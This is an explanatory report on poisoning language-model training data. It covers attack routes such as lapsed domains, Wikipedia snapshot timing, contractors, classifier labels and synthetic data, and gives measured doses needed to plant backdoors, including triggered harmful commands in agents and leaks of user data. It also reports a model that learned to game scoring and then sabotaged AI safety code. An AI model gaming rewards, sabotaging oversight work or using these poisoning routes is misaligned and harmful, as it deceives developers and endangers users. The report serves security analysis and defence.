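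METR was testing a finished model, while Anthropic studied the effect of training in a 2025 experiment. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments that they had chosen because their scoring could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to undermine that code in 12% of attempts. Because the researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, the 12% figure is a poor guide to ordinary training. But the experiment shows that a scoring fault in a programming task can affect a model's behaviour outside programming.

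### Reviewing work beyond the reviewer's knowledge

As models improve, vendors need reviewers who know more than the experts they check, and such people are scarce. Clever reviewers from other fields are poor substitutes. David Rein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the right field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and had full use of the web.

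Training on human approval can make errors harder to spot. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers that models gave before and after this training. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% in a reading task and 18% in a programming task.

In mathematics, software can do part of the reviewer's job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone still has to check that the Lean version states the intended problem, because the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

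For most other subjects, developers are turning to AI reviewers. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise other models' answers, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. This is rare direct evidence about a developer's own training data, though it doesn't give an error rate. The critic also reported faults that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

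AI reviewers may be weakest at spotting tests that let incomplete work pass. OpenAI reports that the engineers in the SWE-bench Pro audit named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

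## Why do quality requirements create points where tampering could occur?

The mistakes that the audits found in expert-written test sets were, as far as anyone knows, accidental. Someone could also plant an error on purpose, and the developer would have to catch it with the same checks. Deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

Developers can't read all of their data, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Every quality check therefore relies on something the developer trusts, such as a respected website, a classifier, a qualified expert, a vendor or a grading model. Anyone who can alter one of these can alter data that the developer believes is good.

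This exposure is serious only if the altered data also gets through the later checks, and it is worse if trusted data counts for more in training. Neither always happens. A filter changes the share of planted text in a dataset like this:

share after = share before × (survival rate of planted text ÷ survival rate of all text)

Quality filtering gives planted text more influence if it scores above average and less if it scores below. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, measured an extreme case of this with harmless material. Its developers hid questions from well-known tests in a large collection of documents and ran several quality classifiers on it. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% would therefore increase the questions' share of the data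 20-fold (1 ÷ 0.05), and using the best pages twice as often as the rest would double it again. *Gaperon*'s own classifier didn't noticeably favour the questions, so the boost depends on how a classifier was trained.

### Links that change and snapshots that don't

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could gain that ability. It describes one weakness in ten image datasets and a different one in Wikipedia.

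Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers chose them. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

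For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains held 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests without supplying any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

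Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article said when it was copied. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have edited an article just beforehand, which the researchers call frontrunning. They estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have entered a snapshot before anyone removed them. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so speakers of smaller languages would face more of the risk.

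The team made no edits to Wikipedia, so it estimated the 6.5% from past editing records. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker far below that figure. The cost of the domains is more certain because it is based on actual prices. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains this way and found none.

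After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added a fingerprint of each image's contents, which lets a user discard any file that has changed. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these fingerprints. But a fingerprint also changes when a site owner resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to its snapshots.

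Joint guidance from governments, published in 2025 by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), treats the data supply chain as a separate risk. Bird & Bird's *AI Data Security in the Spotlight* notes that the guidance names both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks.

It is less clear how far the attacks apply to frontier models. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so a domain's new owner can't change the stored copies. Images are more exposed because developers usually have to download them separately. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether it uses lists of links to collect images.

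*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the people who create data from those who host it, those who define a collection and those who train on it. The owner of a trusted site may not know that its pages are part of a dataset, and then has no reason to guard them more carefully than any other site owner would.

### Filters judge form more than truth

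A quality classifier can't detect why someone wrote a page, so it could rank a carefully written lie highly. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a classifier's developers read the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked samples and found that the best were well structured and full of knowledge, while the worst were badly written or uninformative.

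*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested filters on text and code that opponents of AI produce to spoil training data. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that supplies crawlers with material containing deliberate errors. Of its code samples, 66.5% had invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. An open filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, so filtering would have left the ratio of poisoned to real code almost unchanged. The pipeline checks format and structure, but not whether code works as described.

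Selecting post-training data for quality can also let harmful examples through. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that quality selection removed many openly harmful examples, but that some highly rated examples still weakened a model's safety training.

The examples used to train a classifier could also be tampered with, and a small set of labels can affect how an enormous amount of text is filtered. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, people labelled 2,520 documents as high or low quality. The Portuguese project *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) followed FineWeb-Edu's method, starting from a language model's grades of 700,000 documents. Changing just 25 labels would alter 1% of the Polish set, but would require access to the project's files. DataComp-LM took some of its examples of good text from popular Reddit posts, which any user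 can write and vote on, so an outsider could have influenced those examples without breaking into anything. However, a few posts among 400,000 documents would probably have had little effect.

### What filtering does stop

Crude tampering mostly fails. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* removes common spam phrases, duplicate and near-duplicate documents, and passages repeated across documents, so posting one message thousands of times achieves little. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of hidden changes to pretraining data, a standard quality classifier marked all the altered texts as low quality, but the researchers hadn't tried to make them look natural. Zhang and colleagues found that filters removed most of the nonsense pages that some sites generate to trap crawlers, but a trivial change to the pages undid most of that protection.

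Outsiders also can't know which pages a developer will crawl and keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, calculated the odds for comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and put test comments into saved copies, leaving the live sites alone. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and an open pipeline's filters then kept 5.5% of the pages containing them. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

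0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would need roughly 75,000 attempts to get 100 poisoned pages into the dataset, a success rate of about 0.13%. That protects against someone who needs a particular page to survive, but much less against someone with automated software who doesn't care which pages survive. As a share of Common Crawl's pages, 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data.

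Most of the losses also had little to do with detecting tampering. Pages with their original comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, and deduplication made no difference. Advertisements weren't a viable route because their text usually isn't in the copy of the page that a crawler saves. The estimate covers a single pipeline, and it may be too high because the researchers couldn't see which sites block automated comments.

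The argument that quality requirements protect against tampering is strong for clumsy or narrowly targeted attacks but weaker for patient ones, where the remaining protection depends on how many altered documents it takes to change a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

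### Experts and the vendors behind them

A paid expert has a much better chance of getting tampered data into training than an outsider, whose web posts make up a tiny share of the data and are unlikely to be used. A contractor who writes 50 of the 5,000 tasks in an order supplies 1% of it, which is a hundred times the share of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought. Most of her work will probably reach training, because the vendor wants it and the developer has paid for it.

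Vendors designed their checks to catch careless or unqualified people, so a competent expert with bad intentions could pass them. A hurried reviewer may also miss a subtle fault. Even small changes can have large effects. In the contract-review example, removing one penalty from the rubric was enough to reward a model for inventing a right to cancel.

A contractor normally affects one customer's order, but someone inside a vendor such as Mercor could affect several leading developers. If those developers use the same training environment, one altered grader would affect them all. An outsider with a stolen password might also be able to change files after the last quality check. But a large vendor can afford better security than a small one, and it would lose several of its best customers at once if its security failed.

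According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the joint government guidance expects organisations to require vendors to verify the integrity of the data they supply. This helps against intruders but is much less effective against a dishonest vendor, because the vendor would be checking its own data.

### Does tampering with post-training data require an insider?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that outsiders can poison pretraining data by publishing material and hoping that developers collect it, which they call a "spray and pray" operation. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so they conclude that an attacker needs insider access to poison it. They define insiders as employees with legitimate access to the developer's systems.

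The conclusion is too strong. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne themselves allow one exception, in which users give a thumbs-up to bad answers and the developer trains on the ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, also includes manipulated feedback. Attackers could also tamper with public code, since developers such as DeepSeek take coding tasks from GitHub, where strangers write the code and the tests.

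Contractors are the largest exception. They write demonstrations, rubrics and graders, but they aren't the developer's employees and have no access to its systems. An attacker could therefore contribute to post-training data by getting hired as a contractor, or by buying one of the contractor accounts that people have offered for sale. Banerjee and Aarne list supply chain compromise among the methods a hostile state could use, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about insiders.

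An attacker doesn't need insider access, but it makes an attack much more reliable. An employee can study the filters, choose what goes into the final dataset and change it after the last check. A contractor can do none of these things and may never learn whether a developer used her work.

Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data, but they offer no measurements. Vendors and developers clearly spend a lot on checking the quality of expert work, but they publish almost nothing about checking it for tampering.

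Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers and rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They think misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, may become capable of such attacks in the near future. They largely dismiss attackers who want money, because theft and ransomware pay better. That may be right for criminals who would need a hidden backdoor, but a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products also has a financial motive and could use simpler methods. Banerjee and Aarne also omit activists, although the people behind Poison Fountain are openly trying to spoil training data.

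### Models that write and grade data

A single model can rewrite or grade billions of pages, whereas a contractor may handle dozens of tasks. Synthetic data is one of the four main sources for *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, and OpenAI uses unnamed third-party models to produce some of its synthetic data. A developer that uses another company's model depends on that company's training data and on all the checks applied to it.

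Rewriting stops some kinds of tampering but not others. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the strange-looking strings meant to disrupt a model disappeared. But the rewritten text still conveyed about two thirds of the planted claims, such as the claim that one car maker is better than another. The new wording also makes these claims harder to trace back to the original page.

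Grading models can also miss altered data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model failed to filter out altered training examples even after researchers told it exactly how they had altered them and what the result would look like. A grader's mistakes can also carry over into later projects, because developers reuse graded datasets such as FineWeb-Edu.

### Secrecy helps both sides

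Outsiders can't inspect a developer's training tasks as they can a public test set. Two developers that bought the same environment could compare copies and notice if one had changed, but they are competitors and are reluctant to show each other what they train on. An expert who writes a task usually can't check whether the version a developer trained on still matches what she wrote.

Secrecy also makes tampering harder to plan. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their sources and filtering tools, which an attacker can study in advance. A closed developer doesn't reveal these, but it loses the outside readers who might have spotted tampering.

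No single check covers all of these routes. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Atlantic Council, 2025) argues for matching protections to the kind of data. The table lists the main places where someone could alter training data.

| Entry point | Access needed | Reach | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of links | Ownership of a lapsed domain | Everyone who downloads the files afterwards | Fingerprints, in some datasets |
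| Wikipedia snapshots | Ability to edit articles | Every model trained on that snapshot | Volunteer editors, bans and editing limits |
| Websites and their comments | Control of a site, or permission to post | Any developer that collects and keeps the page | Moderation, filters and deduplication |
| Quality classifiers | Influence over the labelled examples | All text the classifier scores, including in later projects | Comparing small models trained on the results |
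| Expert tasks and rubrics | A contractor's account | Usually one order, but possibly a large share of it | Hidden checks, reviewers and automatic tests |
| A vendor's systems | A staff account or stolen password | Several developers if they share the product | The vendor's security and the developer's acceptance checks |
| User feedback | An ordinary user account | Models trained on that feedback | Mostly undisclosed |
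| Models that write or grade data | Influence over the model or its inputs | Everything it writes or grades | Use of several models, and comparison with sources |
| The developer's own datasets | An employee's account or stolen password | Potentially every stage of training | Access controls and logs, mostly undisclosed |

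## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

The difficulty of poisoning a large model depends on whether the attacker must alter a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. Until recently, researchers described attacks by share, which makes large models look well protected. Someone who needed 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens would have to produce 10 billion tokens, as much text as 100,000 books, and get all of it into the dataset. If an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, adding clean text doesn't make it harder, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put them.

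### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence that the number of altered documents needed stays roughly fixed as models grow comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

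The altered documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input, but write normally otherwise. The team measured the change with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

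The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four with 250, and by the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs show that the smallest model learned the behaviour last and most weakly. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the calculation is

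250 × 1,680 = 420,000 altered tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data, about 22 times their share of the other model's data. The attack worked at both shares, so within this range the number of documents mattered more than their share of the data.

But the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Reflection trained Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, and 250 such documents would be about 0.0000018% of that. The pretraining experiments published in 2026 used smaller models than this experiment did, so they don't extend the range of sizes tested. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour a model could learn, because any random text will do. And the team put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment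 didn't test how likely they would be to get past a developer's filters.

Anthropic argues that the finding gives attackers little practical help, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the data, and an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. But the team's smaller experiments give a reason to think that one very long page might not affect a model as much as 250 separate documents do.

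### What moves the number

For those experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of altered data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many altered examples the model had seen.

A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When the team put more altered examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of adjustments. When whole batches consisted of altered text, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. It made little difference whether those batches came early or late in pretraining.

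The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. A formula the team fitted to these runs implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more altered examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. The number needed rose from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest.

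The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Success again depended on the number of altered examples rather than their share of the data. In this experiment, the order of the data also mattered a lot. The attack worked best when the team spread the altered examples evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the start, training on enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

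Clean training weakened the Pythia backdoor too, but much more slowly than training aimed at the planted behaviour. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. However, the team knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would include the right examples only by luck.

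### Does a planted behaviour survive post-training?

People mostly use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does little harm. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether backdoors from altered pretraining data survive post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, after altering 0.1% of the tokens (100 million). They then used clean demonstrations and preference data to turn the models into assistants.

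The team tried four behaviours in separate models. Three survived: producing gibberish, repeating confidential instructions from the prompt, and favouring a particular product or a false fact. The fourth, obeying harmful requests, did not. Gibberish survived even when the altered share was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. All the models used the same amount of data, so this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the share of altered data from the effect of its total amount.

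The fourth behaviour failed, but in a well-known Anthropic experiment from the same year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models. The difference may be due to how they planted the backdoors. They fine-tuned finished models on a large amount of malicious data, much more than a few documents in a pretraining set.

The most worrying recent result concerns agents, which act on a computer as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% altered. The altered data was meant to make the models run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers then trained each model to operate a command line, using clean demonstrations, preference data and automatically scored tasks.

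The team gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another. With the first kind of trigger and a different style of altered document, it succeeded on 3.2%. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the altered models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

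The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the model didn't yet know how to act as an agent. It appeared once the demonstrations in post-training had taught the model to do so. For the 92.7% agent, the figure was 92.0% after demonstrations and 91.3% after preference training, so the later stages barely changed it.

These rates look high because they allow 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% would correspond to about an 8% chance on each try if every prompt were equally vulnerable, and to a higher average chance if some were more vulnerable than others. Even an 8% chance of running a harmful command is alarming in an agent that people use thousands of times a day.

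Hu and colleagues also tested smaller shares of tampered data, using the less effective trigger and one training run for each share. The success rate was 20.0% with a share of 0.1%, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The smallest share had a higher success rate than one 20 times as large, which shows how noisy single runs are. The last two rates correspond to about 8 and 14 of roughly 1,000 test prompts.

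That smallest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, and the model then produced a harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly less text, 420,000 tokens, but reliably made a model produce gibberish. Although the two teams used different models and measures, such a large difference in results suggests that the amount of tampered text required depends heavily on the behaviour.

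### False beliefs

An attacker may not need a trigger, because false statements can affect every user who asks about the subject. In 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, and the model's harmful answers increased by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 articles needed for this cost $5. Models altered this way still matched clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge.

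Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, assuming that tampered text must still make up 0.001% of the training data. If the number needed did not grow with the training data, 2,000 articles would be enough, but nobody has shown that the 250-document result holds for false beliefs.

Graf and colleagues measured a milder belief, a preference for one company over its competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tested how often each favoured the company promoted in the altered data. A score of 50% would mean no preference. When 0.1% of the data was altered, the largest model scored 19.0 percentage points higher than a clean model after pretraining, but only 2.6 points higher after post-training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through post-training, and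 the two largest kept less than 15%.

Graf and colleagues altered as little as 0.001% of the training data. At that share, the effect after pretraining grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. If only the share mattered, the effect should have stayed about level. But they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the altered text grew from 26,000 tokens for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest. The result fits the idea that the total amount of altered text matters, although the larger models may also have learned more from each example.

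Graf and colleagues also use 250 documents as the target for someone posting comments on websites. That comparison is doubtful because their comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment.

### Are larger models easier to change?

Larger models usually pick up harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones when they are fine-tuned on tampered data. Dillon Bowen and colleagues found this by fine-tuning more than 20 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. Their experiment included the largest models of any described here, but they tampered only with the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

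The evidence from pretraining is mixed on whether larger models are easier to tamper with. Souly and colleagues used a fixed number of tampered documents and found that model size made almost no difference, although the larger models had also seen far more clean text. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, and the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that after post-training, the larger models had lost more of the planted preference.

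One likely reason is that the clean post-training data contained no examples of what the agent should do when it saw the trigger, so post-training didn't correct the harmful command. But a preference between two car makers is part of how a model answers questions in general, and post-training changes that for every question. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in model size, data and testing method.

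### Altered post-training data

Post-training can undo the effects of tampered pretraining data, and an attacker can avoid this problem by tampering with the post-training data directly. But the smallest amounts that researchers report to be effective are often a much larger share of the dataset than in pretraining, partly because post-training datasets are so much smaller. A hundred examples make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000.

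In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested tampering with preference data by changing some of the recorded choices so that a harmful answer was recorded as the preferred one whenever a trigger was present. Altering 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers when the trigger was present from 75% to 44%. To make the finished assistant obey harmful requests, however, they had to alter about 5%. The reward model's mistakes reach the assistant only through a second round of training, and much of the effect was lost in that step.

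*Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines agents that learn from records of earlier agents' actions, such as browsing the web or using software. Altering 2% of the records was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a trigger appeared. In a dataset of 5,000 records, that would be 100 records, which a couple of contractors might supply.

A developer can also pass a trait from one model to another without any visible sign of it in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only if the two models had the same starting point. All of the training examples came from the altered model, so the experiment doesn't show how little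 tampered data would be enough.

### When clean data makes poisoning worse

Mixing in clean data can either weaken or strengthen this kind of transfer. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the transfer almost stopped once a quarter of the data came from an ordinary model, but it also reports new experiments in which clean data strengthened the transfer.

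Clarke and colleagues told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain name. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other prompts. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many such lists without the clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers.

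The likely explanation is that clean examples help the model tell two features apart. In the altered lists, the name always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model can attribute the German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

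strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of altered examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the altered ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists each explanation. With the team's values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and *q* = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 altered examples alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones added. With only 100 altered examples, the result can't exceed 6%, however much clean data there is. In the experiment, too, the model needed about 500 altered examples among the 100,000 clean ones. But the team chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match between 76% and the measured 72% isn't evidence for the formula.

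The effect also appeared with examples of cheating on tasks. The team paired these examples with an instruction that asked for cheating, a technique developers use to keep the behaviour from spreading to other situations. When later given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time if it had trained only on the cheating examples, and 15.7% if most of its training data was clean. A model without this training did so 4.3% of the time. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data separately could therefore miss the effect it has when mixed with other data.

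Clean data on unrelated subjects mostly didn't produce the effect. A second model learned German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 altered examples. All the language models were small, and the team has not tested pretraining.

### Why there is no single threshold

The table shows the smallest amount of tampered data reported to work in each experiment, or the amount tested if the attack failed. Most teams tried only a few amounts, so the true minimum could be lower.

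| Experiment | Data altered | Behaviour | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Worked at all four sizes, without post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of tokens | Survived post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Obeying harmful requests | 0.1% of tokens | Did not survive post-training |
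| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a harmful command | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries, after post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | Medical misinformation | 2,000 articles | 4.8% more harmful answers |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for a company | 0.001% of tokens | 2.3 points after post-training, largest model |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% success |
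| Rando and Tramèr | Preference data | Obeying harmful requests | About 5% of choices | Worked in the finished assistant |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Records of actions | Leaking user data | 2% of records | Over 80% success |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering in German | About 500 examples | Worked when mixed with 100,000 clean examples |

Studies report the amount of tampered data in different units, and converting the units doesn't make the amounts comparable. A document had about 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment and about 200 in Hu and colleagues'. Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. It can mean that a model nearly always misbehaved, that it did so once in 32 tries, or that its average answer shifted by a few points.

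For some kinds of damage, the share is still the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, planted no backdoor and measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary clean text. The increase in perplexity roughly followed

damage = C × (altered share)ᵃ

If training responded smoothly to small changes, the exponent *a* should be 2, and halving the altered share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and both *a* and *C* changed with model size and training length. So even for general damage, a share that is harmless in one model may harm another.

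Competition from clean text probably explains much of why some attacks need a fixed number of tampered documents and others need a fixed share of the dataset. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so a trillion extra clean tokens may contain nothing that contradicts the backdoor. A false claim about vaccines competes with the accurate pages on the subject, and the number of those pages grows with the dataset. A fixed number is therefore most plausible for behaviours tied to a rare trigger and least plausible for false claims about widely covered subjects. Little-known subjects fall in between, because a few hundred planted pages could outnumber the accurate ones.

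## Has training data been tampered with in practice?

People have tried to tamper with training data outside the laboratory. In 2018 Elie Bursztein of Google reported that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter. They marked spam as legitimate mail so that the filter would learn from the false reports. No public case yet establishes both that someone tampered with a frontier model's training data and that the tampering changed the model.

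Fully proving a case of tampering requires evidence that someone altered or planted data, that a developer trained a model on it, that the model changed as a result, and that whoever tampered with the data intended that change. The table summarizes the current evidence on each point for the best-known cases.

| Case | Did someone alter or plant data? | Did it enter training? | Did a model change? | Was that the aim? |
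|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Pravda websites | Yes | Likely, but not shown | Not shown, since chatbots found the pages by searching | Probably |
| Text on GitHub and DeepSeek's R1 | Yes | Claimed | Claimed, without a control test | Apparently |
| Chinese state media | Yes, the state controls it at the source | Yes, in an open dataset, with signs of it in commercial models | Yes, in an experiment, with signs of it in commercial models | Not shown |
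| Artists' altered images | Yes | Unknown | Only in experiments | Partly |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | Yes |
| The Mercor breach | None reported | None reported | None reported | The reported aim was theft |

### Training or search?

Press accounts often describe a chatbot as "poisoned" when it has only found a false web page. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a made-up article about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. The journalist ranked himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating his claims.

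The speed suggests that the false answer came from retrieving the journalist's page at answer time, not from training data as Schneier's title implies, because developers take months to collect data, train a model and release it. If the journalist deletes his page, the false answer should soon disappear, whereas deleting the page wouldn't remove a falsehood learned in training.

A researcher can tell the two apart by asking the same question with search switched off, or by asking about a false claim that first appeared after the model's training data ended.

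### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the group suspected they were meant for web crawlers and called the practice "LLM grooming".

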